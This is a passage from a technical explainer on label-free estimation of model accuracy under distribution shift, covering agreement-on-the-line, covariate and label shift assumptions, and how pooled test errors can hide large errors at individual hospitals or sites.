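Each pair of models gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the models' site accuracies. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 equations, usually more than there are unknowns, and ALine-D uses least squares to find the accuracies that fit them best.

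Suppose models A, B and C have source accuracies of 88%, 86% and 84%, or 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on the probit scale. Their agreements are:

| Pair | Source agreement | Site agreement | Mean site accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 (84%) | 0.65 (74%) | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.90 (82%) | 0.40 (66%) | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.80 (79%) | 0.45 (67%) | 0.70 |

The best line through the three agreement points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4. ALine-S therefore subtracts 0.4 from each source accuracy on the probit scale, which gives 79%, 76% and 73%. For ALine-D, the formula gives the last column, which for A and B is 0.65 + (1.15 − 1.00) = 0.80. With three models, the equations have an exact solution. A's estimated site accuracy is 0.80 + 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.70, or 76%, while B's is 82% and C's is 69%.

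ALine-D ranks B above A at the site, although A was more accurate on the source. B agrees with both A and C more often at the site than the line predicts, while A and C agree with each other less often than it predicts. In ALine-D, this counts as evidence that B has lost less accuracy than A. That inference is reasonable if a model that disagrees with the others is usually the one that is wrong. It would be misleading if A were right and B and C shared a mistake.

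### Why the lines might match

The pattern has no complete explanation. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves part of it for a simplified two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the second layer is trained. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and disagreement is the mean squared difference between two models' outputs. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the shift changes how their features vary together.

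If such networks have more random features than training cases and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), then as their width varies, disagreement on shifted data is an exact linear function of disagreement on the source data, with the same slope as the line for error. With regularisation, the relation is only approximate. It does not hold if there are fewer features than training cases, or if the two networks share their random weights and differ only in their training samples.

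The proof covers only the slope, but ALine-S depends on both the slope and the intercept, and Lee and colleagues show that the intercepts can differ. In the FMoW example, the slopes are almost identical, and nearly all of the 1.7-point error comes from the intercepts.

### Is a straight line a safe sign?

Agreement-on-the-line has a check that the confidence methods lack. A site can plot the agreement between models without labels and distrust the estimate if the points don't lie on a line. The check works in Baek and colleagues' data, where agreement is scattered on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and ALine's average errors on both are larger than on nearly all the other datasets.

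On iWildCam, the two lines differ. For a model with 75% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 57% and the accuracy line gives 67%. On Camelyon17, the lines nearly coincide. For a model with 95% source accuracy, one gives 76% and the other 75%. But the accuracy line there accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so a particular model may be far from it. On the test set closest to the hospital's case, the check therefore correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but it doesn't provide an alternative.

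Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement and accuracy lines both have R² values above 0.99, but for a model with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Someone without labels would have seen an almost perfect agreement line and had an estimate 4 points too high. When Baek and colleagues compared the slopes of the two lines across 1,000 random groups of ten models, CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six straight-line datasets where the difference was statistically significant.

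Lee and colleagues found a more direct counterexample when they trained their simplified networks on tissue patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on patches from another. Disagreement followed a line, but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in how labels relate to inputs. Their networks are much cruder than those a hospital would buy, and when Baek and colleagues tested deep networks on this dataset, both accuracy and agreement were scattered. But Lee and colleagues' explanation applies to any model. If pathologists at the new hospital use a stricter definition of tumour, every model's accuracy changes while the agreement between models stays the same.

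A shared shortcut causes a similar failure. Suppose 10% of the normal patches at a hospital have a dark stain that every model classifies as tumour. Accuracy on normal patches falls by up to 10 points, but the models all agree on the stained ones. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, observed this on a larger scale. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, then tested them on equal numbers from each group. In three of the datasets, the class was correlated with an irrelevant feature; for example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors.

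In those three datasets, accuracy on the minority group followed a curve when plotted against accuracy on the majority group, even after the probit transform. Agreement followed a higher curve, so an accuracy estimate based on it would be systematically too high. In the other three datasets, which had no such shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly. Liang and colleagues suggest that models that rely on the same shortcut make the same errors, which inflates their agreement.

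The agreement pattern was itself curved, so a check for linearity might catch some of these cases. The check would need enough models, with a wide enough range of accuracy, to tell a curve from a line, so three or four similar models would not suffice.

Models with higher accuracy on the source can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which class was correlated with region, and corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised the wrong labels, those with higher source accuracy did worse on the shifted test set. The trend was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when networks trained on the noisy labels did not memorise them.

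A label noise rate of 50% is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues plotted accuracy, not agreement, so their experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch the reversal. If agreement still sloped upwards, ALine-S would give its highest estimate to the network that actually did worst. More training data may not help, because in an artificial version of the problem with noisy labels, a larger training set raised source accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

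### Models that start from the same place

Baek and colleagues mostly tested networks that had been trained on the task for a long time. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data, and adjust it lightly. Copies made this way may be too alike for their agreement to be informative. If they agree as often at the site as on the source data, the agreement line is the diagonal, and ALine-S returns the source accuracy as its estimate for the site.

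*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports experiments that varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used. Only random initial weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, agreement stayed close to the diagonal. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random initial weights, 37% with reordered data, and 36% with different subsets.

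This differs from what Jiang and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch, where disagreement came closest to error when the copies were trained on separate data. A developer therefore can't assume that any set of varied copies will work, and a poor choice tends to make the estimate too high.

Language models fine-tuned from different foundation models can also be compared. Fine-tuned OPT, GPT and Llama models followed one accuracy line and a matching agreement line on question answering and text classification. Mixing differently pre-trained vision models is riskier, because earlier research found that they can follow separate accuracy lines. Agreement did not reliably predict the performance of pre-trained models used without fine-tuning. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line for fine-tuned image models.

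Another approach is to change the models instead of the estimator, using test-time adaptation to update them on unlabelled data from the site before use. According to *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), this strengthens the linear relations for both accuracy and agreement. The estimate then applies to the adapted model, so a hospital would have to use that version instead of the one the developer validated.

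### What the method costs a site

AC, DoC and ATC each need only one model, but ALine needs several with the same classes, along with their predictions on both source and site data. Where agreement lies on a line, Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 models were usually enough, and adding more did not always reduce the estimation error. Mixing network designs gave better estimates on two versions of CIFAR-10, but on FMoW, ten networks of one design gave better estimates than ten of different designs.

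Saving versions of one network as it trains, and treating them as separate models, takes less compute than training several networks. Baek and colleagues saved a version every five passes through the training data on CIFAR-10 and after every pass on ImageNet. The estimates were slightly worse than with independently trained networks, with average errors of about 2 points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and about 4 points on a newly collected version of ImageNet.

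The developer could easily keep such versions, but a hospital normally receives only the finished model. To use ALine, the hospital would have to get the saved versions from the developer or train comparison models on the developer's data, which may include patient records that the developer can't share.

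## What must be true of a site for any label-free estimate to be right?

Confidence methods and agreement methods both use labelled source data and unlabelled cases from the site. Garg and colleagues prove that no amount of this data is enough to determine a model's accuracy at the site. Every label-free estimate also needs an assumption about how the site differs from the source.

### Identical scans, different accuracy

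Suppose a chest X-ray model is right on 95% of common scans and 70% of rare ones. In the source data, 90% of scans are common, so source accuracy is 92.5%. At a new hospital, half the scans are of the rare kind. If the model is as accurate on each kind as before, its accuracy there is (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%.

Now suppose the hospital has a new scanner that loses faint detail in the rare scans. Some diseased lungs produce images that only healthy lungs produced on the developer's scanner. The model's accuracy on rare scans drops to 40%, and its overall accuracy is 67.5%. Suppose also that the collection of images is the same as in the first case, and only the correct answers differ.

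The model then makes the same predictions with the same confidences in both cases, and any second model agrees with it equally often. Every label-free method must therefore give the same estimate in both, however many unlabelled scans it uses. An estimate of 82.5% is 15 points too high if the scanner has changed the meaning of the images. An estimate of 75% is 7.5 points off in either case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

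Garg and colleagues consider someone who knows exactly how inputs and labels are distributed at the source and how inputs are distributed at the site. A classifier's accuracy at the site is identifiable if only one value is compatible with that knowledge. They show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if one's assumptions leave just one possible distribution of labels given the input, p(y | x), at the site.

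Anyone who knows p(y | x) and the inputs can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. If the evidence doesn't determine p(y | x), it can't determine the accuracy of every classifier. Suppose, for example, that two different versions of p(y | x), A and B, both fit the evidence in a two-class problem. Take a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and class 1 wherever A makes it less likely. Its error is higher under A than under B on all those inputs, so its accuracy depends on which version is true.

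Someone who knew p(y | x) at the site could also build the best possible classifier for it by predicting the most likely class for each input. So in general, estimating accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best model for the site.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the argument, whereas a hospital has one particular model. If two relations happen to give that model the same accuracy, the hospital doesn't need to know which is true. ATC's balance condition is a weaker requirement of this kind, though unlabelled data can't confirm it either.

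A similar limit applies to prediction sets, which list several possible classes for a case instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, without labels from the site, useful sets with a guaranteed hit rate for every class require a restriction on p(y | x) there.

### Covariate shift and label shift disagree

We can identify accuracy if we assume either covariate shift, which keeps p(y | x) fixed, or label shift, which lets p(y | x) change only with the class frequencies. Garg and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions fit the same data.

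Each case has one measurement, x. In the source data, the two classes are equally common, and x follows a normal curve with variance 1 in each class, centred at −1 for class 0 and at 1 for class 1. At the site, the measurements look like a mixture of the same two curves, with 20% of cases from the curve centred at −1 and 80% from the curve centred at 1. The model predicts class 1 when x is greater than 1.

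If the change is label shift, class 1 now makes up 80% of cases. The model misses half of class 1 and wrongly flags 2.3% of class 0, so its error is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 2.3% = 40.5%. On the source data, where the two classes were equally common, the error was 26.1%.

Under covariate shift, the proportion of cases in each class at a given x is the same at the site as in the source data. At x = 0.5, for example, 73% of source cases belong to class 1, so 73% of site cases must too, whereas under label shift the figure would be 92%. Across all values of x, class 1 makes up only about 67% of the site, and the model's error is 29.5%. The two assumptions therefore give error estimates that differ by 11 points, even though the data are identical.

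The size and direction of the difference depend on the model's cut-off:

| Model predicts class 1 when | Source error | Site error, covariate shift | Site error, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 1 | 26.1% | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| x > 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| x > −1 | 26.1% | 22.8% | 11.8% |

The middle row is a counterexample to Garg and colleagues' claim that the two errors differ for every classifier. With the cut-off at 0, the model is equally accurate on both classes, so changing their frequencies doesn't change its overall accuracy. Its error at a given x also depends only on x's distance from 0, and those distances have the same distribution at the site as on the source.

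The mistake is in their appendix, where they write the difference between the two errors as a sum of two terms with the same sign. The second term should have the opposite sign, so the terms can cancel. The mistake also leads them to say that the class frequencies alone determine which error is larger. In this example, that would make the covariate-shift error always larger, which is wrong for the first row. Their main conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two assumptions give different results.

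A hospital can calculate both estimates. If they are far apart, the answer depends on an assumption the hospital hasn't checked. If they are close, the choice between these two assumptions matters little, but both may still be wrong, as with the new scanner.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the developer can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to the source cases that resemble the site's cases. The weight of an input is its frequency at the site divided by its frequency on the source:

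estimated accuracy = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with w(x) = p_site(x) / p_source(x),

where the sum runs over n labelled source cases. In the X-ray example, common scans fall from 90% to 50% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.56. Rare scans rise from 10% to 50% and get a weight of 5. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.56 × 95% + 0.1 × 5 × 70% = 82.5%, which is correct if the scanner hasn't changed what the images mean.

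Real scans don't come sorted into two kinds, so the developer has to estimate the weights. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes one method, which is to train a second classifier to tell source cases from site cases. If there are equal numbers of both, a case's weight is the classifier's odds that the case came from the site. A case with a 0.8 probability of being from the site gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

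The method fails if the second classifier can perfectly separate the new hospital's images from the source images. For example, if every image from the new hospital has a tint that no source image has, every source case gets a weight of zero. Covariate shift may still hold, but it doesn't help with inputs that never occur in the source data. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to relying on a fixed p(y | x) in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*.

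Even with some overlap, a few cases can dominate the estimate. In the X-ray example, if there are 1,000 source scans, 100 rare scans get half the weight. The sampling error in their accuracy is about 4.6 points, which adds about 2.3 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate.

### Class reweighting

The calculation is simpler under label shift because the model's accuracy on each class stays the same. The developer measures accuracy by class on the source, estimates the class frequencies at the site, and averages the class accuracies using those frequencies as weights.

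Lipton and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the model's own predictions. Take again the model that catches 70% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If a share q of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, the model should flag

0.70 · q + 0.05 · (1 − q)

of all patients. If it flags 24.5%, then q = (0.245 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 30%, which gives the accuracy of 87.5% calculated earlier for such a ward. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations based on the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of this correction in the 1960s.

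The method works for a biased or badly calibrated model, which AC can't handle. Besides label shift, it needs every class at the site to occur in the source and the equations to have a unique solution. If the model flagged healthy and sick patients equally often, q couldn't be estimated from the flagged share. A weak model makes the estimate very sensitive to error. If it flagged 10% of pneumonia cases and 5% of healthy patients, the divisor would be 0.05, and an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of 20 points in q.

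Another approach uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes it as a search for the class weights that make the site's data most likely. The procedure starts with a guess at the class frequencies, adjusts each case's probabilities to match, averages them to get a new guess, and repeats. This uses more information, but Moreo finds the procedure very sensitive to the quality of the probabilities.

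Neither approach can distinguish a change in frequency from a change in appearance. Suppose 30% of patients at the hospital have pneumonia, but the model catches only 50% of them because of a poorer scanner. It then flags 18.5% of patients. The calculation treats this low number as a result of less pneumonia, giving q = 21% and an estimated accuracy of 89.8%, more than 2 points higher than it would be without the poorer scanner. True accuracy has fallen by 6 points to 81.5%.

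### When labels and a few features change together

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption, called sparse joint shift, that allows both kinds of change within limits. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features must keep the same distribution among cases that share a label and the same values of the changed features.

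For example, a new variant of COVID-19 might infect older people more often. This breaks covariate shift, because the chance of infection given a person's age has changed. It also breaks label shift, because the infected group is now older. But if people of the same age and infection status have the same symptoms as before, sparse joint shift still holds, with age as the one changed feature.

Their method, SEES, tries to identify which features changed. For each small set of candidate features, it searches for weights that depend only on those features and the label, applies them to the source data, and compares the result with the features and predictions observed at the site. The accuracy estimate uses the weights from the set with the closest match. SEES has a version for discrete features and another for continuous ones.

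Chen and colleagues simulated the variant with real COVID-19 test data. On the source, 40% of both young and old people tested positive, while at the simulated site 50% of the young and 80% of the old did. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between the source and the site. The discrete version of SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a gap of 16.7 points. Lipton and colleagues' method estimated 26.3 points, and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6. Chen and colleagues designed this shift to fit their assumption, so the result mainly shows how badly the other two methods can do when their own assumptions fail.

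They also tested real differences between US states, training a model on one state and estimating its accuracy in another. On employment data, the root mean square error, which penalises large errors more than the MAE does, was about 3 points for SEES and 5.2 for each of the other two methods. On income data, it was 1.9 or 2.4 for SEES, depending on the version, and 3.0 and 3.4 for the other methods. These figures average over all pairs of states, so the error for a particular state could be much larger.

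The assumption identifies accuracy only if the unchanged features still distinguish the classes well enough, which is impossible if more than half of the features can change. SEES becomes less accurate as more features change, and it does slightly worse than Lipton and colleagues' method when only the class frequencies change. It suits tables of facts such as age, occupation and symptoms. A new scanner can alter every pixel of an image, so the change isn't sparse.

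### When class frequencies stay the same

Lu and colleagues assume almost the opposite of label shift, namely that the site has nearly the same class frequencies as the source. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), gives each site case a provisional class. It chooses the classes that have the highest average probability under the model, while keeping the overall class frequencies equal to the source's. The estimated error is one minus that average.

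Without the matching requirement, COT would assign each case its most likely class, and the average transport cost would be one minus mean confidence, which is AC's error estimate. The requirement can only raise that cost, so COT never estimates a lower error than AC.

The earlier model labels 40% of a hospital's patches as tumour when only 20% are. If its confidence is 0.95 on every patch, AC estimates its error at 5%, although the true error is at least 20%. If 20% of source patches are also tumours, COT has to move 20% of the hospital's patches from tumour to normal. Each of these patches counts as 0.95 in the average and each of the others as 0.05, so COT estimates the error at 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%, which is much closer than AC's estimate.

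But if the hospital treats more cancer patients and 40% of its patches are tumours, the model may be right on 95% of all patches. COT would still estimate an error of 23%, 18 points too high, because it takes any unexpected class frequency as a sign of mistakes.

Lu and colleagues call their assumption natural and say it fits most real-world shifts. Benchmarks with artificially balanced classes, such as Camelyon17, can make it look safer than it is. Zang and colleagues make the same assumption for radar, where the share of echoes that contain a target could easily differ between a busy area and an empty one.

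A variant called COTT replaces the average cost with a threshold, much as ATC replaces mean confidence, because a few very high costs can distort an average. COTT remains close to the best available method. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, report an average error of 6.7 points for COTT across image benchmarks, compared with 6.5 for their own method.

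Their method adds outside knowledge by combining the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from many sources. This can help if CLIP recognises things that the original model misses. But they still assume covariate shift, and in the scanner example CLIP would receive the same images in both cases and so give the same answers.

### A comparison under each kind of shift

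Moreo compared methods from three fields whose researchers rarely work together. Calibration corrects a model's probabilities, quantification estimates how common each class is in unlabelled data, and accuracy prediction is the problem discussed here. For two-class tasks, he proved that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two.

A perfect quantifier would tell a hospital what share of its flagged patients had pneumonia, and what share of its unflagged patients did. From those shares, the hospital could count the correct flags and correct non-flags and calculate the model's accuracy without knowing any individual's diagnosis. The three problems are therefore missing the same information, so borrowing a method from another field doesn't remove the need for an assumption.

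For covariate shift, Moreo trained three language models to classify reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp as positive or negative, and tested each model on sets of 250 reviews that ranged from all source data to all target data. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four simpler types of classifier, and drew test sets in which the share of positive cases varied from 0 to 100%.

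He compared ATC and the regression version of DoC with LEAP, a method that assumes label shift and solves equations for the whole confusion matrix at the site. The baseline assumes that accuracy is the same as on the source. Averaged over all datasets and models, the absolute errors in percentage points were roughly:

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 5 | 11 |
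| DoC with regression | 4 | 5 |
| ATC | 4 | 8 |
| LEAP | 5 | 5 |

LEAP ranked first under label shift but was no better than the baseline under covariate shift. ATC did well under covariate shift and less well under label shift. DoC did well under both. For the label-shift tests, however, Moreo fitted DoC's regression on samples whose class frequencies were artificially varied in the same way as the test sets', and he acknowledges that this may have given it an advantage. A developer would need to know the type of shift in advance to fit the regression this way.

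The ranking of methods for estimating class frequencies was almost reversed between covariate shift and label shift. TransCal, a calibration method, was the best under covariate shift and the worst on average under label shift. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which type of shift they have before choosing a method.

The covariate-shift test may not isolate covariate shift. Mixing film reviews with reviews of businesses changes the inputs, but the same words may also imply different ratings in the two. All three collections have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the experiment doesn't cover a site where the inputs, the class frequencies and the meaning of the inputs all change together.

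### Which assumption is each kind of site likely to break?

Lipton and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. It best fits one hospital over time, such as during a pneumonia outbreak, when the scanner and staff stay the same. COT's assumption fails in such an outbreak. The covariate shift assumption fails too, because a patient with the same cough or ambiguous scan is more likely to have pneumonia than before.

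These assumptions are harder to meet when the model moves to a different hospital. A different scanner, staining method or mix of early and late disease changes how tumours look, which breaks label shift. Disease rates usually differ too, which breaks COT's assumption. Covariate shift would still hold if the images left no doubt about the diagnosis, but a new stain may produce images unlike any in the source data, leaving importance weighting with no similar source images to reweight. If the new hospital's pathologists also use a different boundary between tumour and normal tissue, an estimate based on any of these assumptions will be right only by luck.

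For camera traps, the covariate shift assumption nearly holds, because a clear photograph usually shows which animal is in it wherever the camera stands. But every photograph from a new camera has a background that no source photograph has, so importance weighting lacks the overlap it needs. The label shift assumption fails because the background is part of the image, and zebras at the new camera stand in front of different trees. The resident species and the share of empty photographs also vary between cameras, which violates COT's assumption, and class reweighting can't account for a species missing from the source data.

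Garg and colleagues offer a possible way around the background problem. Both covariate shift and label shift can hold for a summary of the input rather than the whole input, if the summary contains everything relevant to the label. A summary of the animal's shape and markings, without the trees, might satisfy label shift at a new camera. It is hard to know whether a network's internal features are such a summary. They are not if the network has learned to associate certain species with certain backgrounds.

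When the site is a region, class frequencies and appearance are both likely to change. In the FMoW satellite images, Africa's mix of buildings differs from that of other regions, and buildings of the same type can look different across continents. Sparse joint shift allows for both changes in principle. It may suit census-style records from different states, but satellite images don't separate neatly into a few changed features and many unchanged ones. Using only older African images as the source would remove the differences between continents but not the changes over time.

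## Why can an estimate be right for the pool and wrong for each site?

A label-free estimate can match the accuracy on a pooled test set even if its assumption fails at every site in the pool, because an estimate that is too high at one hospital can offset one that is too low at another.

### How site errors cancel

AC, DoC and ATC are all averages over cases. Once the developer has fixed the source quantities, each method gives every case a number that doesn't depend on the other cases. For AC the number is the confidence, for DoC it is the confidence minus the source overconfidence, and for ATC it is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If site k holds a share πₖ of the pool's cases, then

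pooled estimate = Σ πₖ · (estimate at site k).

True accuracy is an average over cases too, so it follows the same rule. Subtracting one from the other gives

pooled signed error = Σ πₖ · eₖ,

where eₖ is the signed error at site k. Positive and negative terms offset each other, so

|pooled signed error| ≤ Σ πₖ · |eₖ|.

The pooled error equals the average size of the site errors only when no two sites have errors of opposite sign. Otherwise, errors partly or fully cancel in the pool, and the pooled error is smaller. A pooled error of 10 points therefore means the site errors average at least 10 points in size, but a pooled error of zero doesn't limit how large they can be.

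Suppose three hospitals contribute equal numbers of cases, and a health authority requires an accuracy of at least 70%:

| Hospital | True accuracy | Estimate | Signed error | Decision based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 86% | −9 | Approve (right) |
| B | 85% | 84% | −1 | Approve (right) |
| C | 60% | 73% | +13 | Approve (wrong) |
| Pool | 80% | 81% | +1 | |

A test on the pool would find an error of 1 point, but the errors at the three hospitals average 7.7 points, and the authority approves a model that is wrong on four in ten of hospital C's patients. A separate estimate for hospital C is closer than the pooled figure of 81%, which would be 21 points too high there, but it isn't close enough to change the decision.

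The inequality also weights sites by their number of cases, while an authority that decides site by site might count them equally. If one hospital supplies 90% of the cases and has an error of 10 points, and nine small ones have errors of 1 point, the pooled error is 9.1 points but the average over hospitals is 1.9. The pooled error is then much larger than the error at most sites.

### Estimates drawn towards the average

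In the example, the true accuracies span 35 points and the estimates only 13. Estimates that vary too little from site to site will produce this pattern of errors. Let Ā be the pooled accuracy and Aₖ the accuracy at site k, and suppose the estimate moves only a fraction b of the way from one to the other:

estimate at site k = Ā + b · (Aₖ − Ā).

The signed error is then (1 − b) · (Ā − Aₖ). These errors cancel in the pool, whatever the value of b. The estimate is too low at every site with above-average accuracy and too high at every site below the average, and the error grows with the distance from the average. With b = 0.4, the three hospitals would get estimates of 86%, 82% and 72%. The pooled estimate would be exactly right, but the absolute errors at the sites would average 8 points, and the authority would still approve the model at hospital C.

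Estimates based on confidence behave this way when confidence responds to only some of the causes of error. Suppose hospital C's accuracy is 20 points below the average. Faint images account for 8 of those points and lower confidence by the same amount. The other 12 come from confident mistakes on an unfamiliar type of tumour. The estimate falls by only 8 points, from 80% to 72%.

Fitting a correction to pooled labels can also force the site errors to cancel. Suppose a developer chooses the temperature so that mean confidence equals accuracy on a labelled pool. AC's pooled error is then zero, so unless its error is also zero at every site in the pool, AC must be too high at some sites and too low at others.

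*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that earlier methods usually overestimate accuracy on real benchmarks, and by more when true accuracy is lower. The estimates again vary too little with true accuracy, but they are also too high on average. If the errors at three sites were +1, +4 and +13, the pooled error would be +6, which would reveal a problem but understate the error at the worst site by more than half.

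### A pooled agreement line may fit no site

ALine, the method based on agreement between models, can give a pooled estimate that differs from the weighted mean of its site estimates. The agreement between two models is an average over cases, but ALine then applies the probit transform, which is nonlinear, and fits a line through the results, so its final estimate is not such an average.

Consider two hospitals with equal numbers of cases where accuracy and agreement follow the same line, so that ALine-S would be right at each. On the probit scale, every model loses 0.2 at the first hospital and 1.2 at the second:

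| Source accuracy (probit) | First hospital | Second hospital | Pool (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% (1.0) | 78.8% | 42.1% | 60.4% (0.265) |
| 93.3% (1.5) | 90.3% | 61.8% | 76.1% (0.708) |
| 97.7% (2.0) | 96.4% | 78.8% | 87.6% (1.156) |

The pooled points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.89, although the line at each hospital has a slope of 1. The pooled line gives 76% for the model in the middle row. This estimate is correct for the pool, but 14 points too low for the first hospital and 14 points too high for the second.

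The check for a straight line doesn't reveal this error, because the pooled data pass it. This also happens with real data such as the FMoW satellite images. Baek and colleagues found an almost perfectly straight agreement line for its five regions together, although accuracy in Africa is about 20 points below the pooled accuracy.

If the hospitals differ more, the pooled points follow a curve instead of a line, and ALine-S can be right at both hospitals and wrong for the pool. The inequality for AC, DoC and ATC therefore doesn't hold for ALine, whose error can be smaller at every site than for the pool. A site with access to several models can avoid the problem by fitting the line to its own cases.

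### Averages over models and over test sets

Published errors often average a second time. For AC, DoC or ATC on a pooled test set, the MAE over M models is

MAE = (1/M) · Σₘ | Σₖ πₖ · eₘₖ |,

where eₘₖ is the error for model m at site k. The formula drops the signs only after the errors at different sites have cancelled. A small MAE is therefore compatible with large errors at every site for every model.

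It can also hide a large pooled error for a particular model, and such errors may be concentrated among the least accurate models, which a hospital most needs to reject. Baek and colleagues found that ATC was generally inaccurate for models with low accuracy on the shifted data.

Averages over test sets depend on which sets a study includes. For their tests on new categories of familiar objects, Garg and colleagues use 99 test sets per dataset, and 95 of them contain artificially corrupted images. If the error were 4 points on each corrupted set and 25 points on each of the other four, the mean absolute error (MAE) would be 4.8 points.

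Their FMoW average covers twelve sets: two time periods, each with all regions together and each of the five regions alone. Only two of the twelve are for Africa alone. ATC's MAE of 2.7 points could come from an error of 1 point on the other ten sets and 11 points on those two.

The choice of test sets affects how well these methods appear to work. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues found that most of the ten methods they tested ranked models well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. They note that earlier studies relied mostly on corruptions. Those studies may therefore overstate how well the methods work at a new hospital or camera.

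Correlation also fails to measure how far the estimates are pulled towards the average. Across the three hospitals, estimated and true accuracy have a correlation of 0.99 and a rank correlation of 1. By either score the method would look nearly perfect, even though it leads to the wrong decision at hospital C.

### What to report instead

A study that has labels for checking its estimates can report the signed error and the number of cases at each site. The signs show whether errors cancel across sites, and plotting the errors against true accuracy shows whether the estimates are pulled towards the average. The study can also identify the site with the largest overestimate, which is 13 points in the example.

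When sites are small, the figure for the worst site should come with a margin of uncertainty. With 20 labelled cases and a true accuracy of 80%, a site's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points. Among hundreds of sites this small, a few will show large errors by chance alone.

The third figure to report is the rate of wrong decisions at a stated minimum accuracy, counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. In the example, one of the three approvals is wrong. The share of unsuitable sites that were approved is more informative, and here it is one out of one. If 95 of 100 hospitals are suitable, a method that approves all 100 makes only five wrong decisions but detects none of the unsuitable hospitals.

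The size of an error doesn't determine whether the decision is wrong. With a minimum of 85%, the authority would correctly reject the model at hospital C despite the 13-point error, but wrongly reject it at hospital B, where the estimate is only 1 point too low. A study should therefore report decision rates for several plausible minimums.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also decides whether a model is suitable for a site. The filter predicts the probability that each classification is correct, and compares the mean at the site with the mean on labelled source data. It declares the model suitable only if a statistical test indicates that accuracy has fallen by less than a chosen margin, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The user sets a limit on the rate of wrong approvals, but the method can guarantee that limit only if the predicted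 probabilities match accuracy at the site closely enough.

### Calibration within every site

AC is right at each site if the model is calibrated within each site:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p, site = k) = p, for every p and every k.

AC, DoC and ATC can each be right under weaker conditions than this. But for an estimate to be right at a site, those conditions must hold within that site, and they can hold in the pool without holding at any site.

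*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two hospitals. A model assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a group of patients at each. At the first hospital 85% of the group are ill, and at the second 95% are. If the groups are the same size, the model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled patients, but AC is 5 percentage points too high for the first group and 5 too low for the second.

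Any single value that replaces the 0.9 will be at least 5 points off at one of the two hospitals. Wald and colleagues propose choosing the correction that minimises the squared error at the worst site instead of in the pool, which limits the largest error but can't eliminate it. They suggest that if no single correction works for every site, that is a sign that the model relies on spurious features, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

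Yu, Bates and colleagues measured the effect on AC in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022). They treated each laboratory batch in RxRx1, the set of cell images, as a site. They fitted a single temperature to pooled labelled images from four batches, then tested AC on other images from those batches and on images from 14 new batches. For one standard network, AC was off by an average of 9.6 points even in the batches that had supplied the labels, and by 13.7 points in the new batches.

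Their remedy lets the temperature depend on the image:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each labelled site.
2. Use linear regression to predict those temperatures from the network's internal features.
3. For each new image, predict a temperature from its features and use it to adjust the confidence.

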